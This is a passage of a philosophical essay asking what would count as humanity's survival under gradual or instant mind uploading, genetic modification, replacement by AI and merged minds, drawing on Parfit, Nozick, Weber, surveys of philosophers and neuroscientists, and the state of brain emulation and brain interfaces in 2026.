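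People are happy to settle by decree what counts as a heap, for instance by saying that ten grains are a heap and nine are not. Few would accept a decree on whether they will be alive tomorrow, but it seems acceptable to settle in this way whether a country still exists. As Pummer notes, most of us think that a country's persistence just consists in facts about such things as its members, territory, culture and government. Weir gives the example of England, where there may be no definite answer to whether it was the same nation before and after 1066.

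Humanity as a whole is more like a country than a person, so a guarantor can choose which descendants count as humanity without claiming to have discovered the boundary. The boundary would be partly arbitrary, like a voting age. It would not settle whether individuals survive. If uploading kills everyone who is uploaded, those people have still died, even if their uploads count as humanity.

### Whether speed matters in itself

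Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement has no metaphysical advantage over scan-and-copy uploading, in which technicians freeze, slice and scan the brain, then build an artificial one from the data. They assume that the two procedures produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom. They then connect the two through a third procedure, in which artificial neurons monitor the living ones from inside the skull and take over all at once when someone flips a switch.

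Scan-and-copy differs from the instant switch mainly in distance, since the new brain may be across the room. But an artificial neuron inside the head also sits some tens of microns from the cell it replaces, and across billions of neurons those shifts add up to hundreds of kilometers. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person should survive a displacement of microns but not one of meters.

Replacing a brain's neurons with artificial devices all at once differs from replacing them gradually only in rate. Finishing in 100 days would require replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would require replacing a million every second. If gradual replacement preserves a person and instant replacement does not, then either some exact rate is fatal or the person survives to a lesser degree as the rate rises. In the second case, two physically identical brains would contain different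 proportions of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene conclude that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must either both preserve identity or both fail to, and they favor the view that both preserve it.

They anticipate the objection that this is another sorites argument. They reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the dispute over uploading is about whether the two ends differ at all. This reply works on someone with no prior view, but someone already convinced that scan-and-copy is death will take the difference as given, just as everyone does with the heap and the grain.

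Clas Weber offers the best reply in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. He argues that a tree survives the loss and regrowth of its leaves, but if something destroyed all its cells and instantly replaced them, the result would be a new tree. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A new part contributes to this only after it has worked alongside the old parts long enough to become one of them.

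Weber's model is an object with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97 of the working parts are old at any moment after the first few. The number falls to 85 at five replacements per unit, 70 at ten, and zero if all 100 parts are replaced at once. The speed of change therefore matters only because it affects how much of the object carries over from one moment to the next. Weber accepts that there will be borderline cases, and says we already have to accept them for trees and cars.

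The weak point is the three units, which Weber stipulates for the sake of the model. Nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would need to become part of a brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing a million per second would take about a day. At that rate, more than 99.99 percent of the parts would be old at any moment if each new neuron took one second to become part of the brain, and about 96 percent if it took an hour. Weber's reply separates gradual uploading from instant uploading, but it gives little reason to prefer an upload that takes a century to one that takes an afternoon.

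Treating slow and fast replacement as equivalent can also lead to a much bleaker view. In *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, Labukt (2025) thinks you have no self-interested reason to care about a replica, and that replacing your matter slowly is no better than replacing it all at once. He imagines an infection that speeds up the turnover of your molecules without other symptoms. In one version, half of them are replaced every 10 days for 20 days, and in another, half are replaced every 2 days for 4 days. Both versions replace the same total amount, and he sees no reason to hope for the slower one.

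The body already replaces its own material. One study that Labukt cites implies that half the protein in a human brain turns over in about 20 days, so he concludes that you have very little self-interested reason to care what happens to you in a year. He grants that this is hard to accept, and most people would sooner give up one of his premises. Jeff McMahan, one of the philosophers Labukt criticizes, does think that speed matters. By Labukt's account, McMahan would say it is indeterminate whether a person has reason for self-concern if 1 percent of the brain is replaced twice a day for 50 days, which is a faster version of Chalmers's 100 steps.

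### Noticing errors and turning back

Wiley and Koene expressly exclude practical reasons for going slowly from their argument, but for a guarantor these reasons are more persuasive. Suppose uploading has a hidden fault that ruins memory five years after the procedure. If everyone uploads within one year, the fault affects everyone. If 1 percent of people upload each year, the fault is discovered when about 5 percent have uploaded, and the rest can choose not to.

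This works only for faults that somebody can observe. Dave would say that he was conscious and that he was still Dave whether or not either was true. Parfit makes the same point about the Physical Spectrum. In every case the person who woke up would be inclined to believe that he was you, so we would learn nothing about identity by performing the operations. A century of careful trials could show that uploads remember their childhoods and pass every test of character without showing whether the originals had died.

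Consent has a different weakness, which is that a person can agree to every step of a change and still regret the total. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn described a person wearing an electrical device with a dial. In the version in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the wearer gets £10,000 each week for turning the dial up one notch, which permanently raises the current by an amount too small to feel, or nearly so. The offer looks excellent every week, but after 1,000 notches, or about 19 years, the wearer has £10 million, is in agony and regrets the result.

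The puzzle depends on steps too small to feel, but a similar problem can arise when options are hard to rank, as human and posthuman ways of life may well be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how, in such cases, a series of individually defensible decisions can lead to a worse outcome than one that was available all along.

Later generations are in a worse position than Quinn's wearer, who at least remembers life without the current. The people who approve the fiftieth genetic change will never have lived without the first, and earlier changes may have altered what they value. Their lack of regret would be weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Turning back may also be impossible. An upload cannot return to a brain that the scanner destroyed, and a lineage can recover its old genes only if someone has stored them and people still want them.

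According to *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn's own answer is to choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. This conflicts with the standard theory of practical reasoning, under which people should not give up something they would prefer to have, because the wearer prefers one more notch at every setting. A treaty that set a final limit on human modification would create the same tension, because the generation that reached the limit would have to refuse a change no larger than the ones its ancestors enjoyed.

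### People and populations

This discussion began with a single brain, but a population can change slowly in ways that a person does not. Suppose everyone on Earth starts Chalmers's procedure in the same month. Each person changes slowly, at a rate Chalmers thinks survivable, yet after eight years and four months, about a third of a generation, no one has a biological brain.

A population can also change slowly while each member changes abruptly, as would happen if 1 percent of today's population uploaded instantly each year for a century. In the modified lineage, no living person has to change, because the differences arise between parents and children. Chalmers's argument does not apply to that case, since a child is not the same person as its mother, however alike they are.

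Weber's model applies to populations with some adjustment. A child needs perhaps 20 years among other people before it helps run society, and roughly a third of living people are under 20, so about two-thirds of humanity consists of "old parts" at any time. If everyone died and machines later raised children from stored genomes, that share would be zero. This difference may explain why the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next seems like continuation.

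### Drafting a limit

Suppose a treaty lists 100 human traits, counts a change in any one of them as a 1 percent change, and forbids any generation to differ from its parents' generation by more than 1 percent. If each generation alters one trait that earlier generations left alone, all 100 traits will have changed after 100 generations, or 2,500 years, without anyone breaking the rule.

The drafters therefore add a cumulative limit: no generation may differ by more than 20 percent from the population alive when the treaty was signed. If each generation alters new traits, the population reaches this limit after 20 generations, or 500 years. Later generations can still make new changes if they undo old ones. If humanity splits into two branches that alter different traits, the branches can differ from each other by 40 percent while each stays within the limit.

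Several loopholes remain:

- **What counts as a step.** If the treaty speaks of "steps" without a minimum time between them, a laboratory can take 100 in an afternoon.
- **Who changes.** An average change of 1 percent could mean that everyone changes slightly or that one person in a hundred changes completely. At the 20 percent limit, the second reading allows a world in which a fifth of the people are uploads and the rest are exactly like us.
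- **How much each trait weighs.** If "has a living body" is one trait among 100, uploading the whole of humanity is a 1 percent change.

The drafters also have to avoid counting the replacement of individuals as change, or ordinary births and deaths would exceed the cumulative limit within a few decades.

A serious drawback of a fixed baseline is that it preserves one period's traits whether or not they are worth keeping. Around 1800, most people could not read, and about four in ten children died before age five. If someone had made the population of 1800 the baseline and included literacy and resistance to disease among the traits, people today might be close to the limit. A baseline set in 2026 would protect our susceptibility to cancer and dementia along with our capacity for love, and it would bind people 500 years later who had no part in choosing it.

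A moving baseline avoids this by measuring change from a more recent starting point in each age. If the baseline is always the previous generation, the cumulative limit adds nothing to the step limit, and drift has no end. Resetting the baseline less often only slows the drift. With a reset every 50 generations, a lineage could change 20 traits, wait for the reset and change 20 more. It would have altered all 100 traits after 220 of the modified lineage's 400 generations.

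### The criterion applied to the cases

In the slow version of the uploaded population, 1 percent of the population begins the procedure each year and each brain takes 100 months, so the whole change takes a little over a century. In the last case in the table, AI systems with no human ancestry replace 1 percent of the population every five years as human births decline, and the last human dies after 500 years. Neither uploading nor replacement by AI has to wait for a new generation, so for them the limits apply to the share of the population that has changed, and the step limit is 1 percent a year. Both changes would exceed the treaty's stricter limit of 1 percent per generation, but they would meet it if spread over 2,500 years.

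| Case | 1 percent step limit | With a 20 percent limit against a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generations | Counts | Counts |
| Uploaded population, in one year | Does not count | Does not count |
| Uploaded population, over a century | Counts | Counts until a fifth have uploaded |
| Modified lineage | Counts if each generation changes little enough | Counts until a fifth of its traits have changed |
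| Unrelated AI, over five centuries | Counts | Counts until AI makes up a fifth |

The step limit accepts the slowly uploaded population and rejects the quickly uploaded one, even though both might end up with the same memories, characters and hardware. If Wiley and Koene are right, the difference in speed cannot justify treating them differently on grounds of identity, and the limit may wrongly exclude everyone in the fast population. Rejecting the fast uploads could still be reasonable as a judgment about the procedure, since one year leaves little time to find a fault and no time for a generation to reconsider.

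Gradualness gives a clear answer for the modified lineage where species membership did not, because it does not depend on where a taxonomist divides one chronospecies from the next. But it counts the descendants as surviving humanity however strange they become. The slow form of the AI case is a Combined Spectrum for a whole population, and a limit on the size of each step would not be enough to rule out an end state with no humans in it. Weber's model does not exclude this case either, since a machine that had worked among people for 20 years would be as settled a part of society as anyone.

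The cumulative limit would stop both the AI replacement and the voluntary uploading while four-fifths of the population was still human, the replacement after a century and the uploading after about 20 years. Each upload began as a particular person and may remember being one, but this makes no difference under either limit.

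## Psychological continuity

Under a psychological criterion, a person survives for as long as her mind does, and humanity survives if human minds do. Memory is central to this criterion, so an upload who remembers the childhood of the woman whose brain was scanned seems to have a claim to be that woman. Philosophers developed the criterion for individuals, and it needs some revision before it can apply to a species.

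### From Locke to Relation R

In 1694 John Locke added a chapter on identity to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the memory of the prince's life. Locke thought the neighbors would see the same man, but the person would be the prince and would be accountable only for what the prince had done. Locke held that a later person is the same as an earlier one if he is conscious of the earlier one's thoughts and actions, which most readers have taken to mean that he remembers them.

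Thomas Reid found the flaw in Locke's memory test in 1785. In his example, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, while the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible because identity is transitive.

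Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity, which allows indirect links. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a belief. It is strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the life of nearly every actual person. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so an old general can be continuous with the boy he once was even if he remembers nothing about his boyhood.

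Connectedness can fade while continuity remains. If a woman keeps 99.99 percent of her psychological links from each day to the next and never regains a lost one, she has lost half of her original links after 19 years and about 84 percent after 50, but the chain from day to day is unbroken. An upload who changed at that rate for a thousand years would have no direct link to the person who was scanned.

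Parfit used "Relation R" to mean psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. The narrow version requires the normal cause, the continued existence of the brain. Parfit preferred the widest version, which accepts any cause. In his view, you are identical to a future person if Relation R holds between you and that person and nobody else. But he held that Relation R, not identity, is what matters. It gives you reason for special concern about a future person, and it can hold when identity does not.

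### The argument for survival

Suppose that technicians scan a woman named Ann, destroy her brain and start the upload. The argument that she has survived needs five premises:

1. Ann will be whichever single future person stands in Relation R to her.
2. Relation R can run through a scanner and a file, because it does not need its normal cause.
3. The scan captures everything on which her memories, intentions and character depend.
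4. A computer that reproduces her brain's processing has a mind.
5. Nobody runs a second copy.

Animalists reject the first premise. Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that the animal sitting in your chair has a working brain and can apparently think. If you are not that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair, and you cannot tell which one you are. It is simpler to say that you are the animal. An organism cannot turn into a program, so on this view Ann is dead.

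A well-known objection to animalism is that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would expect you to go with it, whereas Olson's view implies that you would stay behind without a brain. Animalists also disagree about death. Sauchelli describes one version in which an organism stops existing when its life stops, and another in which a corpse may still be one of us. On the second version, a planet of well-preserved corpses would contain all of us, but no guarantor could call that survival, so even a correct theory of what we are would not by itself tell a guarantor what to protect.

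People who accept a psychological theory still disagree about the fourth premise. The philosopher John Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system, and it implies that a perfect emulation on an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness. Sauchelli is not convinced that consciousness like ours is possible in digital form.

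Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median respondent gave an 88 percent probability that some brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience, and 70 percent that some machine learning systems could. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible. Even if a guarantor accepted the 88 percent figure, uploading everyone would carry about a one in eight chance of ending all human experience. The real risk would be higher, because a particular upload might not be conscious even if some brain simulation could be.

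Consciousness has to be a separate condition in the criterion, because tests of memory and character cannot detect it.

### Weir's dilemma

People who hope to upload themselves usually want to escape death and enjoy a better life. Bostrom, for instance, writes of the 150,000 people who die every day without access to technologies that might have made them posthuman. Weir argues that the hope of uploading combines two incompatible views of what a person is.

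Weir accuses transhumanists of relying on an intuitive view of identity to explain why they want to upload and on a revisionary view to explain why uploading would work. In the intuitive view, identity is an all-or-nothing fact beyond any physical or psychological pattern, and it seems to need something like an indivisible soul. Survival then matters enormously, but nobody has a reason to think that a soul would follow a data file to a computer. In the revisionary view, which Parfit held, a person's survival just consists in certain continuities. Uploading might preserve those, but if Parfit is right, survival as such no longer matters.

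Ernest Sosa would reply that Parfit reasoned in the wrong direction. Someone who loves cubes and learns that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces should start to love such solids, not give up on cubes. Likewise, if identity turns out to be unique psychological continuity, we should value that. Weir counters that a man who prizes amethyst because he thinks it prevents drunkenness can reasonably change his mind on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on whether our concern for the future rested on a belief in something like a soul. Many people who have never believed in souls still dread death, which favors Sosa more than Weir allows.

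Weir also says that anyone who values continuity for its own sake should prefer modest enhancements, which preserve more of the links. He adds that he has no interest in leaving behind a digital replica and would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles.

His argument poses only a limited problem for a survival guarantee, because it concerns what Ann has reason to want for herself. A guarantor could want humanity to continue without expecting anyone now alive to survive. But a guarantor who persuades people to upload by promising that they personally will escape death has to face the dilemma on their behalf.

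### One scan, two running copies

The fifth premise fails most easily. The technicians have Ann's scan on file, so they could start it on Computer 1 and Computer 2 at the same time. The two uploads could not both be Ann, because they would be two people and she was one. Neither would have a better claim to be her than the other.

The no-branching rule adds a uniqueness requirement to psychological continuity. Under this rule, Ann survives if only one computer is running but not if both are. Her survival therefore depends on a second computer that may be on another continent and has no effect on the first. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" The rule also gives strange results if the technicians start Computer 2 a year late. Either Ann lived on Computer 1 for a year and then ceased to exist although nothing happened to her there, or she was dead all year because of something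 that had not yet happened.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), handles unequal copies better. A later person is Ann if that person grew out of her, resembles her closely enough and is closer to her than any rival. If one of two copies has lost some memories, the complete one is Ann. If two copies are equally close, neither is Ann. The theory still makes Ann's survival in a copy depend on which other copies exist, since the damaged copy would have been Ann if the complete one had never started.

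David Lewis avoided the tie by arguing that if Ann is going to split, two people have been sharing her body all along, and both survive. Weir repeats Parfit's objection that if someone destroys Computer 2 a week later, the person who ended up there is gone, although somebody psychologically continuous with her is still running on Computer 1. Lewis conceded that in such a case she could reasonably want only that somebody continuous with her exist, not that she herself survive.

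Parfit argued that neither copy is Ann, but that she should not mind much, because each copy has the relation to her that makes ordinary survival worth having.

| View | One running copy | Two equal copies | Two copies, one less complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-branching rule | Ann survives | Ann does not survive | Ann does not survive if both are continuous with her |
| Nozick | Ann survives | Ann does not survive | Ann survives as the more complete copy |
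| Lewis | Ann survives | Two people survive | Two people survive if both are continuous with her |
| Parfit | Ann survives | Ann does not survive but keeps what matters | Ann does not survive but keeps most of what matters in both |
| Animalism | Ann does not survive | Ann does not survive | Ann does not survive |

The no-branching rule gives an absurd result when applied to everyone at once. Suppose eight billion uploads are running and an operator starts a second copy of each as a precaution. Under the rule, every original person has then ceased to exist, so a guarantor who had adopted it would have to declare humanity extinct even though 16 billion contented uploads were running.

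Nozick also imagined a case about a group, in which three of the twenty members of the Vienna Circle, philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile, kept meeting in Istanbul. They heard that all the others were dead and concluded that they were now the Vienna Circle. After the war they learned that nine members had been meeting in America throughout, so the Istanbul group had not been the Circle. If humanity works in the same way, a minority who upload themselves are not humanity while most people stay biological, but they could become humanity when the last biological person dies. A guarantor should not use such a test, because its preferred successors could pass it by outliving their rivals.

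Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, proves that structural criteria cannot break certain ties between descendants. The framework records a thing's states over time, the modifications that lead from one state to the next, and the later features that could descend from each earlier feature. A criterion is structural if it uses only this record and ignores arbitrary names. If swapping two descendants leaves the whole record unchanged, every structural criterion must accept both, reject both or leave both undecided.

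Shkrob illustrates this with algebra. Over the real numbers, x² + 1 does not factor. Over the complex numbers it factors into (x − i) and (x + i), and swapping i and −i throughout leaves the structure unchanged. Calling i rather than −i "the" square root of −1 is therefore a convention, and choosing one of two identical uploads as Ann would be the same kind of convention.

As Shkrob acknowledges, the result follows from the definition of a structural criterion. It also depends on how much the record contains. Someone could add serial numbers and pick the copy with the lower number, but would then have to explain why serial numbers matter. Ann could name an heir before the scan, and a court could respect her choice. That would decide who gets the house without showing which copy is Ann.

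A guarantee of humanity's survival does not require a single successor. When some people left Africa and others stayed, both groups continued humanity. Shkrob's result rules out choosing between equal branches, but a guarantor who accepts all of them does not need to choose.

### What people think about uploads

Philosophers lean toward calling uploading death. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take their 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 did. Only some of them answered a question about whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation is survival or death. Of those, about 54 percent accepted or leaned toward death and 27.5 percent toward survival. On personal identity in general, though, about 44 percent favored a psychological view and 19 percent a biological one.

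Some philosophers therefore seem to accept psychological continuity but doubt that an upload would have it. Doubts about consciousness may be part of the reason. Caviola and Saad note that, in the same survey, about 36 percent of philosophers of mind favored functionalism about consciousness, the view that a state is conscious because of the role it plays rather than what it is made of. Functionalism was the most popular position but fell well short of a majority.

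Studies of the public have mostly measured moral reactions to mind uploading. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported four studies with 952 participants, who read about a scientist transferring his mind out of his body. People who knew more science fiction approved more, and people more prone to sexual disgust condemned it more. Those who feared death or condemned suicide also approved more, which suggests that they did not see uploading as suicide, though they could approve of the procedure without believing that the scientist survives it.

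Sara Weaver and John Turri tested identity more directly in *Personal identity and persisting as many* (2018). Across a series of stories about duplication, participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. If that is the ordinary concept, the no-branching rule has no support from common sense. The ordinary judgment has a logical price, however. As Weir notes, if one thing is identical to another, they must share all their properties, and two uploads soon differ in what they see and where they are. (Other experiments suggest that people care more about moral character than about memory, a finding that matters for a criterion of human values.)

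The third premise, that a scan can capture what memory depends on, is for neuroscientists to assess. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them, including memory specialists, for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70 percent agreed that long-term memory depends mainly on the patterns and strengths of connections between neurons. Yet the median respondent gave only about a 40 percent chance that memories could be extracted from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same chance that a preserved brain would contain enough information to build a working emulation.

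Multiplying that 40 percent by the 88 percent from Caviola and Saad gives about 35 percent. The figures come from different groups answering different questions, so the product is only a rough guide. It also leaves out the chance that the upload is a new person.

### The state of brain emulation in 2026

As of late 2026, nobody has uploaded a human being, a mouse or even a fruit fly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. Asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

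To build a brain emulation, researchers must record a brain's activity, map its wiring and combine the results in a working model. Mapping has advanced the most. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Recording has advanced less, and as of September 2025 no method had captured every spike from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

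In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A video showed the insect walking, grooming and feeding. The Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) that programmers had built those movements into the body and that the brain model only switched them on. With such a body, even a random signal could produce movements that look like a fly's. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, acknowledged in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the company could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body.

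In September, Google and the Janelia research campus released better data, a wiring map of an adult male fly that covers more than 166,000 neurons (TechSpot, *Google mapped a fly's nervous system*, 2026). Enthusiasts soon made demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly could play only the one song its maker had trained it on. Google Research also announced, in *A connectomics milestone*, a preliminary dataset that joins activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva, a combination that Zanichelli and colleagues had called exceptionally rare.

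One of the Carboncopies Foundation's questions about the fly is whether the model carries the memories or connection strengths of a particular individual. This question is especially important for a continuity criterion, because a model that carries neither is a generic fly. Engineers could one day build a billion generic human brains that think and feel as we do, without any of them being the continuation of anyone.

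Forecasts of full brain emulation differ widely. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, put emulations of a zebrafish larva and a fruit fly three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey expected a worm emulation around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought AI could speed up the work, in which case emulations would arrive sooner than the later forecasts.

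### From one mind to a species

Even if uploads were perfect, a criterion that required psychological continuity for each person would fail for ordinary generations. A daughter does not remember her mother's wedding, and our descendants will not be psychologically continuous with any of us. If humanity survived only through the psychological continuity of persons, the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next would count as extinction. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* notes that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct. The key difference seems to be that others will survive them.

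The criterion can still work if it is applied to the population as a whole. Children learn to speak from people who already speak, and they also take on skills, stories, grudges and unfinished projects. Two generations are culturally connected if one learned a good part of its way of life from the other, and culturally continuous if a chain of such connections joins them. Together, these relations are the species-level counterpart of Relation R, with teaching in place of memory.

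Over long periods, a chain of links between successive generations has to be enough. Ten thousand years ago nobody could write, and we know no one's name or language from that time. We have few direct cultural links to those people, though farming is one. Yet hardly anyone would deny that they and we belong to one continuing humanity. A criterion that required strong direct links would exclude us as well as our remote descendants.

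In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) imagines a case where the chain breaks because each generation starts from scratch, unaware of the ones before. No culture is passed on, even though the line of descent is unbroken. Finneron-Burns suggests that the losses include people's connections to those who came before and will come after, and their knowledge of what others have done.

Under the cultural version of the criterion, humanity would end with the first such generation. That is too strong, since Frick's people could still fall in love, invent a language and bury their dead. Excluding them would be a mistake that harms real people.

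A milder version of the break could happen to living people. Sauchelli notes that if memory is essential to our survival, an event that cut everyone off from their memories would be an existential risk. If everyone woke up tomorrow unable to recall their own past but still able to talk, read and cook, a strict memory theory would imply that eight billion people had died overnight. But these people could learn who they had been from their diaries and libraries, and humanity would have survived the disaster.

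Cultural transmission is also too easy a criterion to satisfy. An AI that learned everything it knows from human books would have inherited more of our culture than any of Frick's generations, although it has no human ancestors and was not copied from a human mind. If culture were the only criterion, an AI that replaced us would count as surviving humanity, while human children who had never heard of us would not. Cultural transmission can show that one human generation continues another, but it is not enough to establish which beings are human.

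### When everyone survives

Humanity ordinarily survives through new generations, even though each individual dies. If the argument about Ann is sound, every individual in the uploaded population survives, but it is still an open question whether humanity does.

Finneron-Burns does not count uploads as surviving humanity, because her definition also requires human bodies. She grants that uploads might reason, make discoveries and flourish, and might live longer than we do without physical pain. She defends the requirement with Bernard Williams's distinction between what is valuable from the point of view of the universe and what is valuable to us. Who composes symphonies may not matter from the universe's point of view, but we can still care that our own kind does. Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive because Finneron-Burns does not explain why that kinship should matter enough to guide serious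 choices.

Her argument is stronger for AI systems with no human past than for uploads. If Ann survives uploading, the upload is Ann, not a different kind of being that replaced her. If every human survived this way, it would be very odd to say that humanity had ended. Someone who still wants the definition to require bodies can reply that bodies were part of what was guaranteed, and that may be enough to settle what a promise covers.

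However, a group can cease to exist even if all its members survive. An orchestra no longer exists if its players all retire to different countries and never perform again. Similarly, uploading could preserve every human being and still end humanity as a society. If the operators put each upload in a private virtual world with no way to contact anyone else, eight billion people might survive, but they would have no common life to pass on.

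The uploads also create new minds, whose connection to earlier humans depends on how they are made. A copy of an existing upload is a branch, so it is psychologically continuous with someone who once had a body. A new mind that combines features of two uploads and grows up among them is like a child, and cultural transmission connects it to earlier generations as well as it connects our own children. If engineers design a mind for a task and switch it on as an adult, it has neither kind of connection unless someone brings it into the community and teaches it.

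Within a few centuries, humanity's survival would depend mostly on whether the new minds counted as human. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and no upload ever stops running, the original eight billion make up half of it after 70 years and less than 1 percent after 500. A criterion that covered only the originals would then exclude almost everyone. If all the growth came from copying, one man could copy himself until he outnumbered everyone else. If the other uploads then shut down, every remaining mind would be continuous with a real human being and so meet the psychological criterion, but few people would accept billions of copies of one man as the survival of humanity.

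The uploaded population therefore counts as surviving humanity, provided that the uploads are conscious, carry the memories and character of particular people, go on living as a society, and bring up most of their new minds within it. The population would still count if it included duplicates, and it would count as fully if the change took a single year as if it took a century. Accepting uploads that turned out to be unconscious would be the worst possible false acceptance.

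The modified lineage would have no psychological continuity between persons across its 400 generations, but neither would an unmodified one. It counts as surviving humanity if each generation brings up the next and passes on a language and a way of life. A change in emotions does not by itself break this continuity, since parents and children at every stage could still understand one another. The last generation might be able to follow the words of our love poems without understanding why anyone wrote them. They would still meet a criterion based on continuity, because each generation would be linked to the one before it.

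## Merged minds

Psychological continuity does not require the same number of people before and after. If everyone linked their brains and formed one mind that remembered all eight billion lives, every person alive beforehand would be continuous with it, but there would be only one thinker instead of billions.

The word "merging" can refer to three different things. In signal sharing, people pass signals between their brains but remain separate thinkers. In fusion, several people become one thinker. In human–AI joining, a person's brain works with an AI that does a growing share of the thinking. The merged mind in the test case is a fusion.

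### Brain interfaces in 2026

Signal sharing already exists in a crude form. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, describe BrainNet, a 2019 experiment in which three people played a game like Tetris. Two of them watched the screen while electrodes on their scalps picked up whether each wanted to rotate the falling block. A computer sent their decisions over the internet to the third player, who could not see the screen, and delivered them as magnetic pulses to the visual part of the brain. The third player then decided whether to turn the block, and the other two could correct a mistake in a second round. Each of the two sent only one yes-or-no answer per round, which they could have communicated just as well without a brain link.

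The best-known implants connect one person to a device. Alexander's *Have brain-computer interfaces finally arrived?* reports that a growing number of people live with long-term implants and that companies are testing them outside the laboratory as treatments. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials for controlling a computer or robotic arm and for decoding words from thought, and a planned trial for restoring sight. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes Terry, the third participant in the speech trial, whose implant turns the words he thinks of into speech.

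In November 2026 Neuralink received a patent on a closer connection between the brain and a machine, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would place lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into the tissue. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals to them. A patent does not show that a device works, and this one would still connect a brain to a machine.

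Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, thinks humans and machines will become one, according to Vance in *The Merge*. The trials are a long way from that, since a speech decoder turns a patient's words into sound but does not think for him. Lyreskog and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no applications yet used the computer between two brains as a "co-thinker" that adds content of its own. They also judged that existing brain-to-brain interfaces let people collaborate without creating a new joint entity. Nobody has begun to fuse two people. Someone who consults an AI system all day is closer to merging with AI than Terry is, even without an implant.

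### The floating voter

Parfit described fusion in his 1971 paper *Personal Identity* and again in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up with apparent memories of both lives.

When two people merge, all their memories can survive, but some of their desires cannot. Suppose one admires the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, while the other admires the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The cities are close together, so the new person can have both tastes and make both trips. Suppose also that one loves Wagner and votes Socialist, while the other hates Wagner and votes Conservative. Parfit assumes that opposed desires of equal strength cancel out, so the person who wakes up is "a tone-deaf floating voter". If one desire is stronger, it survives in a weaker form.

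The new person cannot be identical to both originals, because then the originals would have been identical to each other. Parfit thinks the new person is best described as neither of them, but he denies that fusion must be as bad as death. How good or bad it is for you depends on how much of you carries over and on what you think of the changes. You should dread this fusion if socialism and Wagner were all that gave your life meaning, but you might prefer it to ordinary survival if you would be glad to lose the traits that cancel out. In the 1971 paper he compares choosing a fusion partner to choosing a spouse, and suggests that a couple might try a "trial fusion" first.

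If Ann branches into two uploads, each has all her memories and her whole character. If she instead fuses with a man named Bob, she has a single successor that is only partly like her. Parfit concludes from fusion that what matters in survival can be a matter of degree.

A rule against branching can miss fusion. If it only excludes a second successor, Ann and Bob both pass when they fuse, which implies that each of them is the fused person and therefore that Ann was Bob. Parfit's 1971 wording avoids this by excluding rival predecessors as well as rival successors, so Bob's continuity with the fused person prevents Ann from being that person. Shkrob's framework for succession has a similar gap. It counts a feature as preserved if the feature has exactly one descendant at every stage, so two features that converge on one descendant both count as preserved, even though the difference between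 them is lost. Shkrob acknowledges this and leaves convergence to future work.

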